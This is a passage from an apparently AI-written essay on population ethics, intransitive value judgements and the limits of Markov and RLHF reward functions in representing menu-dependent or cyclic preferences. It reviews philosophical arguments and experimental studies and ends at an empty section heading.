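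Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2018 for utilities over whole histories of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. Another AI Impacts article, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Shah concluded that maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

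The same freedom makes it hard to learn someone's values from what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person likes apples more than oranges. Another is that the person has a utility function that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Without some limit on the form of the function, we can't tell from the purchases which explanation is right.

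Broome's test offers a limit, since it excludes the function for the twitching creature unless there is some reason to prefer that exact sequence of twitches. But to apply the test, we need an independent view about which preferences are rational, and utility theory doesn't supply one.

The charge also applies less to designing an agent than to describing one. If an engineer writes down u(x, S) before a system runs, the function can rule out many choices. The table above requires the system to choose B from {A+, B}, so choosing A+ from that menu would be a mistake. The engineer's difficulty is filling in the table, because unless some rule connects the menus, a person's judgement about {A, B} gives no information about the value of B on any other menu.

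### What the reward has to record

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward function that depends only on the outcome, so an outcome is equally desirable however it came about. This is close to a mathematical form of the Internal Aspects View. Such a function must assign B a single value, but in the table B's value is 875 when A is available and 1400 when it is not.

In many systems, the reward depends on both the current state and the action. If the agent's state at the moment of choice includes the menu, choosing B from {A, B} can earn a different reward from choosing B from {A+, B}. But if the reward comes later, when the only thing left to observe is a population of twenty people at 70, the two cases look the same. The state then has to include the options the agent passed up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a reward function can't easily express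 the desire to keep a promise unless the state contains the relevant history.

Recording the menu in full requires many more numbers. Ten options would otherwise need 10, but each option can appear alongside any selection of the other nine, which makes 2^9 = 512 menus per option and 10 × 512 = 5,120 numbers altogether. Twenty options need more than 10 million. A rule can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. Voorhoeve's single mark for relevance needs at most 20 for ten options, and the quarter-weight rule computes every value from the welfare levels and a list of who exists in each option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward and utility functions are useful in practice largely because they represent preferences compactly, so a version that lists every menu separately would lose much of their appeal.

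### What Markov rewards can express

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's most recent experience, such as its current state and action. Most reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, uses Markov rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested part of this claim mathematically. They imagined a designer who tries to convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. The task could be a set of acceptable policies (rules for which action to take in each state), a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

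One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Each action is then optimal in each state, because one of the acceptable policies takes it there. Policies that take the same action in both states are therefore optimal too, although Alice wanted to forbid them. The same problem arises with "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the current square. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is going left in some squares and up in others.

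*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states this as an exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of actions for each state such that the set consists of all policies that take only listed actions. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

In these tasks, as with essentially comparative values, whether an action is acceptable depends on something outside the state in which the agent takes it, although the tasks don't involve forgone options.

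Such failures also occur outside special cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, and in nearly all of those environments some of the sets were impossible to express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. Another of their theorems shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Rankings that change with the menu have the same structure.

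Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, went further and worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They began with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A Markov reward and a discount factor represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries, and the other two are:

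- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if one lottery falls between two others in the ranking, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

Their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, concerns time. If the same experience t is added to the beginning of two histories, the strength of the preference between them is multiplied by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. In terms of utility, a history h that now begins with t has the value

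u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t. An earlier experience can shrink a later preference or erase it, but it can't reverse it.

This axiom shows why the state has to record the menu. Suppose an agent first learns whether A is available and then experiences either B or A+, and nothing in the later experience shows whether A was an option. In the table, B is worth 175 less than A+ if A was available and 200 more if it was not. But under the axiom, the difference is γ(t)(u(B) − u(A+)) in both cases. Since γ(t) is never negative, the preference can't reverse, so no Markov reward fits the table. If the later experience does show whether A was an option, B with A forgone and B without A can have separate rewards, which removes the obstacle. Bowling and colleagues report that a follow-up by Abel and others (2022) repaired the two-action example in a similar way, by constructing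 a richer state.

A reward that depends on the whole history needs only the first four axioms. The reward for each step is the change in utility that the step produces. But as Bowling and colleagues note, such a reward generally requires complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

The theorem still requires transitivity over histories, however rich the state is. Bowling and colleagues defend this requirement only briefly, saying that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. If someone's preferences still cycle after we include the alternatives in each history, no reward of either kind represents them. Including the alternatives also doesn't help represent preferences with gaps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.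 *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis axiomatically settled, but Bowling and colleagues settled only the conditions under which it holds. They did not prove that human goals meet those conditions.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several ways to specify goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including constrained objectives, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic. Temporal logic can describe the order in which events should happen, and could in principle refer to an option that was available earlier. The paper also lists it as compatible with dynamic programming, an efficient planning method that is a large part of the appeal of Markov rewards.

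### A reason to change the menu

If values from different menus lie on one scale, an agent that maximizes them may gain by changing which options it has. This is an inference from the form of u(x, S), not a result from the work on Markov rewards, but the running example demonstrates it. With all three outcomes available, the best choice is A+, at 1050. If the agent can first make A impossible, it will face {A+, B}, where B is worth 1400. It then chooses B and gains 350, although B was worth only 875 when A was available. B is worth more because the second ten people now exist whatever the agent chooses, so their welfare counts in full, even though the lives in B have not improved. An agent can also gain by adding an option. If it faces {A, B}, making A+ available raises the best value it can get from 1000 to 1050.

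Voorhoeve's ranking has the same implication if it guides choices between menus. With all three rescues available, one should save the 10,000. If the terminally ill person could not be saved, the billions' claims would become relevant, and saving the billions would rank above everything else. An agent that cared only about reaching the highest-ranked outcome would have a reason to let the terminally ill person become impossible to save.

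One could try to avoid this by refusing to compare values across menus. Choosing within a menu never requires such comparisons, and people's choices don't reveal them, because no menu can include both saving the billions when their claims are relevant and saving them when their claims are irrelevant. But a system that maximizes expected total reward adds and averages rewards from different situations, so it compares values across menus whether or not its designers meant it to.

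A better defence is to treat removing an option as itself a choice. An agent that destroys A and then chooses B has chosen B from a menu that included A, so B should be worth 875 and the gain disappears. This requires the state to include a record of the options that existed before the agent began to interfere, and the designer has to decide how far back that record should go.

Alternatively, one could subtract the value of the best option on each menu from the value of every option on it. This preserves the order within each menu but makes the best option always worth 0, so an agent that always chooses the best option gains nothing by moving to another menu. But a menu of excellent outcomes is then worth no more to the agent than a menu of terrible ones, and the agent has no reason to keep a good option from disappearing.

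## What each consistent ranking has to give up

A designer who doesn't want values to change with the menu has to give A, A+ and B one number each. Leaving ties aside, the three outcomes have six possible orders. Three of these reverse one of the original judgements (A over B, B over A+, A+ over A), and the other three reverse two. Reversing all three judgements doesn't help, because it produces a cycle in the opposite direction.

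### Three repairs of the running example

Each order that reverses only one judgement corresponds to a recognisable moral view.

| Order, best first | Judgement reversed | A view that gives this order | Values of A, A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A+, A | A is better than B | Add up everyone's welfare | 1000, 1200, 1400 |
| A, B, A+ | A+ is better than A | Take the average welfare | 100, 60, 70 |
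| A+, A, B | B is better than A+ | Always count the second ten people at a quarter | 1000, 1050, 875 |

A maximizer of total welfare chooses B. If it can also affect how many people exist, it will choose 1,001 people at a welfare of 1 over the ten people in A, because their total is higher. Parfit called the general version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Many philosophers find this unacceptable, but Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2006), in *The repugnant conclusion*, report that it has been surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids it without equally counterintuitive results.

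A maximizer of average welfare chooses A. It would also refuse to add ten people at 99 to A, and it would prefer a world with one person at 101 to a world with ten billion people at 100. Temkin thinks the strongest objections to the average view involve lives that are worse than nothing. If ten people live at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95, so the average view counts adding them as an improvement.

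The order A, B, A+ also follows if a life improves the world only when its welfare is above some critical level higher than zero. With a critical level of 50, the ten people in A contribute 50 each, for a total of 500, while B is worth 400 and A+ 200. Any level above 40 gives the same order, but a level between 20 and 40 gives B, A, A+, which reverses two judgements. Parfit (2016) points out that this view still implies a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion. With the level at 50, 501 people at 51 would be better than A. The view also counts each good life at 20 as a loss of 30, so a maximizer would rather add one person at −100 (a loss of 150) than ten people at 20 (a loss of 300).

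The third order gives up the judgement that B is better than A+, which seems the hardest to deny. B has higher average welfare, higher total welfare and more equality, as *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, notes of a similar case. A maximizer that always counts the second ten people at a quarter still chooses A+. It would leave them at 20 even if raising them to 70 lowered each of the original ten by only 13, because it counts each gain of 50 as 12.5.

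One might defend the discount as priority for people who already exist. *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta, 2014) describes such a principle, which aims to make the people in the actual world as well off as possible and ignores merely possible people except to avoid harming them. But if the discount applies only to people who don't yet exist, it disappears once they do. A system that starts in A would move to A+ for a gain of 50. All twenty people would then exist, and B would be better than A+ by 200, so the system would move to B, which it ranked last at the start. A permanent discount prevents this, but only by counting the second ten people for less throughout their lives.

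All three orders satisfy transitivity, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. It implies that at least one of the three judgements is wrong, but not which one. Deciding which is wrong requires an argument about the value of adding people, about inequality, or about existing people's claims. A designer who writes down three numbers has taken a position on those questions, with or without such an argument. A reward fitted to people's comparisons also implies a position, and a later section examines the grounds for it.

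### A chain of small steps

The running example has only three judgements that could be mistaken. In the spectrums of pain described earlier, the conflict is spread over a long chain of judgements, so any mistake is much harder to locate. Temkin credits the first argument of this type to the philosopher Stuart Rachels, who developed it in 1993.

This example uses invented numbers. Outcome 0 is two years of torture, with pain at intensity 100. In each later outcome, the pain is 90% as intense as in the one before and lasts three times as long.

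| Outcome | Intensity | Duration in years | Intensity × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1 | 90 | 6 | 540 |
| 2 | 81 | 18 | 1,458 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 118,098 | 4.1 million |
| 20 | 12.2 | 7 billion | 85 billion |
| 44 | 0.97 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

Temkin explains people's judgements about such a chain with two principles. The First Standard View is that a more intense pain is generally better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. On this view, each outcome is worse than the one before. The Second Standard View is that a pain with a severe effect on someone's life is generally worse than one with little effect, however long the milder pain lasts. On this view, outcome 0 is worse than outcome 44.

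A utility function that counts intensity times duration as a loss is consistent with all 44 steps. Each step multiplies intensity by 0.9 and duration by 3, so it multiplies the loss by 2.7. But this function also ranks the torture as far better than the mild pain.

Any utility function that rejects the torture has to reverse at least one step. Suppose that u(44) is greater than u(0). The difference between them is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

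[u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(44) − u(43)].

The sum is positive, so at least one term must be positive, and the function therefore ranks some longer and slightly milder pain above the one before it. The largest term is at least as large as the average, which is 1/44 of the whole difference between the torture and the mild pain.

A function can put the whole reversal into one step or divide it among many.

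| Rule for ranking pains | Steps reversed | Choice from the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply intensity by duration | None | Outcome 0 |
| Treat any pain of intensity 10 or more as worse than any milder pain; otherwise multiply | 1 | Outcome 22 |
| Multiply, but ignore any duration beyond 100 years | 40 | Outcome 44 |
| Consider intensity alone | 44 | Outcome 44 |

Of the three rules that avoid choosing the torture, the threshold rule departs least from the 44 judgements, but it has the strange result that the best and worst outcomes in the chain are next to each other. The best is number 22, with 63 billion years of pain at intensity 9.8, and the worst is number 21, with 21 billion years at intensity 10.9. The rule ranks them by a one-tenth difference in intensity, regardless of the threefold difference in duration. A different threshold would create the same problem elsewhere in the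 chain. Horta makes a related objection to choosing an outcome in the middle of a spectrum, which is that whatever reasons make it better than the next outcome also seem to make it worse than the previous one.

### How widely people share the judgements

Temkin put both questions to an audience of about forty at a lecture in 2012. He asked them to choose between a pain of a certain intensity and duration and a slightly milder pain lasting two, three or five times as long. Everyone thought the shorter pain was better. He then asked about the two ends of his spectrum, a very long life with two years of torture and one with an extra mosquito bite a month instead. He stipulated that the victim would take a pill to forget the torture and suffer no lasting effects from it. All but one person preferred the life with the extra bite. Temkin has asked thousands of people such questions over many years,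 and he estimates that over 95% have given the usual answer to each.

These are a lecturer's estimates, not the results of a controlled survey. If they are right, at least 90% of the people asked both questions must have given both usual answers. But the first question didn't mention any particular intensities or durations. Temkin considers this a strength, because the answer seems to hold for any pain. It also means people agreed to a general rule without examining every step it covers. Someone might accept the rule while thinking of headaches and weeks, but hesitate over a step from 21 billion years to 63 billion. The experiments in the next section ask about specific options.

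The length of these lives has worried many readers, because outcome 44 would last more than 100 billion times the present age of the universe. Temkin replies that a similar argument works with many people living at the same time. If we keep the factor of three, the last outcome needs about 10²¹ people, which is hardly easier to imagine. Larger steps avoid this difficulty. Suppose one person suffers for two years at intensity 100, and each step reduces the intensity by a fifth and doubles the number of people. After 21 steps, about 2.1 million people, the population of a large city, suffer for two years at intensity 0.92. Governments often make decisions that impose small burdens on that many people. Many would still think it worse for two people to suffer at 80 than for one to suffer at 100, though a drop of a fifth is less clearly small than a drop of a tenth.

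### Why a strong optimizer raises the stakes

People rarely face the whole chain. Their choices about pain usually involve durations from minutes to decades, and some very different utility functions match within that range. The additive function and the one that excludes time beyond 100 years give the same number to every pain lasting 100 years or less. A person's choices among such pains therefore couldn't show which of the two functions they had, even though the two rank opposite ends of the chain as best.

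A strong optimizer is a system that can compare a huge range of outcomes and bring about the one with the highest utility. Its choice may depend on a part of the utility function that no human choice has ever tested. This also applies to choices between populations. A maximizer of total welfare that can choose only among A, A+ and B produces twenty people with good lives at a welfare of 70. If it can also create 2,000 people at a welfare of 1, it creates them instead.

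An agent that can reach more outcomes can end up at a different one, even when its utility function stays the same. Horta distinguishes between choosing well in each pair (local maximization) and finding the best outcome in the whole spectrum (global maximization). Suppose an agent follows the threshold rule above, starts at outcome 10, and can move only to neighbouring outcomes. It moves to 9, then 8, and so on to 0, where it stops because outcome 1 is worse. It has reached the torture by a series of improvements. An agent that can search the whole chain chooses outcome 22 instead, so watching only the first agent would reveal little about what the second would do.

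Horta also argues that rejecting transitivity doesn't solve this problem. Someone who rejects transitivity can keep every pairwise judgement but has no guidance on which outcome to choose from the whole spectrum. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, largely agrees but argues that an unhelpful conclusion may still be true.

### Was the discarded judgement an error?

A utility function that overrides the discarded judgement may improve on what people think if that judgement was a mistake, but it leaves something out if the judgement was evidence about what is better. Philosophers who defend transitivity disagree about which judgement is the mistake.

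Michael Huemer, one of its defenders, thinks the mistake is in how people compare the two ends. He thinks people often judge how bad something is by how much aversion they feel when they imagine it, and aversion doesn't grow in proportion to quantity. Nobody feels a thousand times more aversion to a billion years of pain than to a million years. People would therefore give too little weight to very long pains and very large populations even if these were extremely important. He trusts transitivity more because it comes from thinking about how value works and not from an emotional reaction.

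This is a good reason to distrust judgements about outcome 44, but it doesn't establish that badness is intensity multiplied by duration. Temkin defends the Second Standard View partly on the grounds that how suffering is distributed and how it affects people's lives matter, as well as its total. Someone who fully grasped the total could still think that two years of torture ruin part of a life in a way that no number of mosquito bites does.

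Huemer also argues that cycles conflict with dominance, the principle that replacing every part of a collection with something worse makes the whole collection worse. The running example gives a short version of this argument. Suppose three distant planets contain A, B and A+, and we replace each outcome with the one it beats, so that A becomes B, B becomes A+, and A+ becomes A. Every planet is now worse according to the three judgements, but the collection still contains one A, one B and one A+. If it doesn't matter which planet has which outcome, the collection is both worse than before and exactly as good as before.

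A defender of the Essentially Comparative View can reply that different factors may be relevant when one compares whole collections. Temkin also gives an example where two dominance principles conflict. In one world, each person spends their first day in Hell and the rest of eternity in Heaven. In the other, each person spends their first day in Heaven and the rest of eternity in Hell. So many new people appear each day that, after the first day, the newcomers always outnumber everyone else by two to one. The second world is better on every day, but the first is better for every person. Temkin firmly prefers the first world and gives up dominance over times. His example requires infinite time and an infinite population, so someone can accept his conclusion about it and still rely on dominance for three planets.

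In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues against cycles without assuming transitivity. His Badness Principle holds that if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad too, so a cycle can't contain both bad outcomes and outcomes that aren't bad. The principle doesn't rule out a cycle among A, A+ and B, because someone can call all three good.

The first life in Nebel's spectrum contains one year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pain becomes slightly milder and lasts twice as long, while the pleasure becomes slightly more intense and lasts half as long. The last life contains about 34 million years of mild pain and three years of ecstasy. Each life seems worse than the one before, but the last seems better than the first. People who make these judgements will tend to call the first life bad and the last one good.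 But by the Badness Principle, anything worse than something bad is also bad, so if the first life is bad, all the later ones are too. To keep the cycle, one has to reject the principle or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

Temkin questions a similar principle about hairiness. He imagines repeatedly adding many hairs to a head while making their distribution slightly less even. Each change seems to make the head hairier, yet eventually it has a large bald spot and counts as bald. Nebel doubts this, because whatever makes one head hairier than another should also bear on whether it is hairy at all. He adds that it seems impossible to want x and prefer y to x without wanting y. He concedes that none of his arguments for the principle is decisive.

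Even if Nebel is right, a designer still doesn't know which judgement to discard. Nebel tentatively compares the spectrum to the sorites paradox, in which adding one dollar at a time never seems to make a poor person rich. Similarly, a slight rise in blood sugar may not seem enough to make someone unhealthy if another part of their health improves a great deal, but after enough of these trades the person is ill. On this diagnosis, the error is somewhere among the small steps, though perhaps nobody can say where. This supports a utility function that avoids the torture, whereas Huemer's diagnosis supports one that chooses it.

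Handfield (2013) also responds, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, that some pairs of options in the chain may be incommensurate in value, so that neither is better. Nebel objects that this doesn't help with his own spectrum. He argues that if a bad life is worse than any comparable life that isn't bad, then a life that is no better than a bad one must itself be bad, and so must every life to the end of the chain. A designer who accepted Handfield's response would also have to represent incommensurability, which a utility function can't do.

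Some of the case for transitivity comes from language. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe that it sounds like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. This is evidence about how people use "better", but it doesn't help us decide whether A is better than B. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that Temkin's examples contain incompatible beliefs, but finds that most of them don't much incline us to deny transitivity. The exception involves infinity.

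Temkin no longer claims to have shown that transitivity fails. He calls his examples impossibility arguments because their premises can't all be true. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls who keeps changing his mind about which one to let fall. In his reply to Horta, he says that "perhaps, reluctantly", we should give up transitivity. He also denies that the two Standard Views contradict each other, since they are limited in scope and conflict only when combined with transitivity.

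He compares this position with the belief in genuine moral dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save her son or her daughter from the Nazis, but not both. On one view, her reasons to save each child are overwhelming and don't cancel out, so whichever child she saves, she acts against a reason that still holds. If the judgements about A, A+ and B are like this, the one we discard remains a reason after the choice. A utility function can represent a close choice by giving two outcomes nearly equal numbers, but it would give the same numbers to a choice with very strong reasons on both sides as to one with hardly anything at stake.

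## Whether human judgements really form cycles

The conflict between comparative values and a utility function matters in practice only if people actually judge in cycles. Temkin's informal polls suggest that many do, but a show of hands at a lecture doesn't rule out other explanations. Answers in which A beats B, B beats A+ and A+ beats A are evidence for essentially comparative values only if one person holds all three judgements and stands by them. The same answers could also come from one person who made a mistake or from several people who disagree.

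### Three sources of a cycle

Random errors can produce cyclic answers even when someone's ranking is consistent. Suppose someone ranks A first, B second and A+ third, but has an independent 10% chance of picking the wrong option in each comparison. If they get A against B and B against A+ right but A+ against A wrong, their answers form a cycle. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Getting the first two wrong and the third right produces a cycle in the other direction, with a probability of 0.9%. So they give cyclic answers 9% of the time. More generally, an error rate of e produces cycles with probability e(1 − e), which reaches 25% when every answer is a coin flip.

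Pooling people's judgements can produce a cycle even when each person's ranking could be represented by a utility function. Suppose a third of a panel ranks the outcomes A, B, A+ from best to worst, a third ranks them B, A+, A, and a third ranks them A+, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats A+, and A+ beats A, each by a two-thirds majority, as in Condorcet's Paradox.

**Stable comparative evaluation.** Someone who follows the quarter-weight rule gives the same three answers every time and can explain each of them.

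Three kinds of data would help to tell these sources apart.

| Source | The same person answers repeatedly | Reasons given | Someone points out the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The cycle comes and goes | Nothing supports the odd answer | The person corrects an answer |
| Pooling | Each person's answers form a ranking | Different people give conflicting reasons | Nobody has anything to correct |
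| Stable comparative evaluation | The same cycle returns | Different factors matter in different comparisons | The person stands by all three answers |

None of these tests is decisive. People can invent reasons afterwards, and someone who withdraws an answer may be deferring to the principle of transitivity without having found a mistake. The reasons people give still matter, because Muñoz's examples show that a stable cycle can also come from fixed values.

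Repeated choices need careful statistics. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of whether choices fit a single fixed order plus error. To fit, each choice must agree with the order with at least a minimum probability, which can be as low as one half. The test was designed for language models, but it would work for people too. Someone who usually picks A over B, B over A+ and A+ over A fails it for every possible order.

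But that person might keep changing their mind, ranking by total welfare one day and by average welfare the next. The earlier limit for the panel applies here too. If every answer comes from some consistent ranking, the shares for the three judgements add up to at most 200%, and random errors don't raise that limit. If someone answers each question 20 times and gives the cyclic answer 13 times to each, the total is 195%, which changes of mind could explain. If they give it 18 times to each, the total is 270%, which a mixture of consistent rankings would produce only by chance.

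### Experiments on individuals

The best-known experiment is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky predicted that people would choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance when comparing a with e. This rule has the same structure as "more ertnog". He screened 18 Harvard students, selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had each compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Most of the eight showed the predicted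 cycle.

When Tversky interviewed the students, one explained that the chances in neighbouring gambles were so close that the prize decided the choice, while the difference between a and e was too big to ignore. So the student had different reasons for different comparisons. But the students hadn't noticed that their choices formed a cycle, and some firmly denied that this was possible, so they weren't knowingly endorsing one. Because of how the participants were selected, the experiment also can't show how common such choices are.

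Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne (1985) later reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered the same data along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They allowed each person to have a different consistent ranking on different occasions, which leads to the 200% limit described above. Many of the datasets, including some from studies designed to produce intransitive choices, were compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

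Passing the test does not prove that a person's judgements are free of cycles. Someone who really holds a cycle but answers wrongly 40% of the time would give the cyclic answer to each question 60% of the time. That adds up to 180% across the three questions, so this person would pass.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani used decision times to separate noise from preference. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. From how often and how quickly people chose each option, the researchers could often infer which option someone preferred without assuming a particular kind of noise. Among the cycles where the method revealed the underlying preferences, those preferences were nontransitive in 19% of cases in one dataset and 14% in another. This is the best evidence here that some individuals' preferences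 do cycle, though by this measure most of these apparent cycles did not reflect cyclic preferences.

These results give little support to Temkin's cases. A student who ignores a small difference in the chance of winning may be saving effort, and might agree that a is a worse gamble than b after working out the expected winnings. The student's preferences would then be cyclic without betterness being cyclic.

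Research on population ethics is more relevant. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People generally thought it good to create new happy people, which supports A+ over A. They preferred populations with higher average welfare, which supports A over B, but also populations with higher total welfare, which supports B over A. Both preferences support B over A+. Participants prompted to reflect had a stronger preference for higher total welfare, so some people whose initial judgements form a cycle may give up the judgement that A is better than B.

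These average tendencies across groups don't show that any one person holds all three judgements. To test that directly, researchers would ask the same people about all three pairs on several occasions, record their reasons, and then show them A, A+ and B together. The last step would help distinguish a cycle that persists when all three options are present from judgements that change with the options available. None of the experiments described here included this test, either for a Mere Addition case or for a spectrum of pains.

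### How much of the machine-learning case rests on pooling

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the model to produce responses with high rewards. Researchers who propose alternatives often say that human preferences are intransitive, so no reward function can represent them.

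Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that "Human preferences exhibit cycles" and explain that different attributes dominate different comparisons. This sounds like a claim about individuals and closely resembles Temkin's view. But they give no experimental evidence that people have such preferences, and the work they cite there proposes a training method for them.

The formal models usually assume that no individual has cyclic preferences. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors, but their worked example combines three groups of annotators, each with a consistent ranking. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, assume that every evaluator has a strict and complete ranking. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in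 Reward Learning*, give each annotator a utility function with random noise, so any cycle in the underlying preferences comes from averaging over annotators. One of their three real datasets contains people's ratings of jokes, and another contains people's rankings of sushi. A person's ratings or rankings put the items in a consistent order, so these two datasets can't contain an individual cycle.

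The most striking mathematical result is in Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The researchers prove that cycles in the majority preferences, which no reward function can match, become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

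1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking, drawn independently and with every ranking equally likely. Liu and colleagues exclude individual cycles because they would make it impossible to align a model even with one person. So the theorem leaves out exactly the people whose values are at issue here.

The probability of a cycle rises with the number of responses. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 5.6%) give a cyclic majority. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%. But the expected share of all triples that are cyclic stays at 5.6%, however many responses there are. With many responses, a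 cycle somewhere in the data is therefore nearly certain, but a reward function could still match most of the comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also considered a less uniform population, using the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed limits, cycles again become almost certain as the number of responses grows, though the constants depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

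Adding annotators can make cycles less likely. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. If the weights all differ and the number of responses is fixed, the majority in a large enough panel will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which contains no cycle, so any cycles in such a case come from having too few annotators. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that cycles become certain as the annotator pool grows, but the theorem takes the limit as the number of responses grows. Every comparison stays even only if the weights are equal, and then chance decides the majorities however large the panel is.

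Pooling can also produce lasting cycles when groups really disagree, as in the three-way panel above. For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimated by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings give a cyclic majority. As a real example, they cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, which found a cyclic majority among Danish voters, again in a group's judgements rather than an individual's.

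Preference datasets are badly suited to measuring cycles in individuals. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. Nearly all come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. "Later and with a higher score" is a transitive relation, so these comparisons can't form a cycle, whatever the voters think. The paper's transitivity tests examine language models rather than people.

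Even when annotators compare responses directly, the usual analysis discards the information needed to identify a cycle in one annotator's judgements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that most methods use only the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another. They add that RLHF often treats conflicting answers as noisy observations of a shared truth, when the conflict may reflect real differences between people. Neither interpretation covers an annotator whose own answers form a cycle.

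Pooled data can still reveal such annotators in extreme cases, when the shares for the three judgements add up to more than 200%, as they did in the imagined panel. A developer could check existing data for such totals, provided that the annotators for each pair are large random samples from the same population. The shares in the three-way panel add up to exactly 200%, so they give no sign of individual cycles.

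Much of the machine-learning case for "intransitive human preferences" therefore rests on pooling different people's judgements. Cycles that arise from pooling are a good objection to using a single reward function for a group, but giving each person their own reward function would avoid them. It would not remove any cycles within an individual's own values.

### Language models as judges

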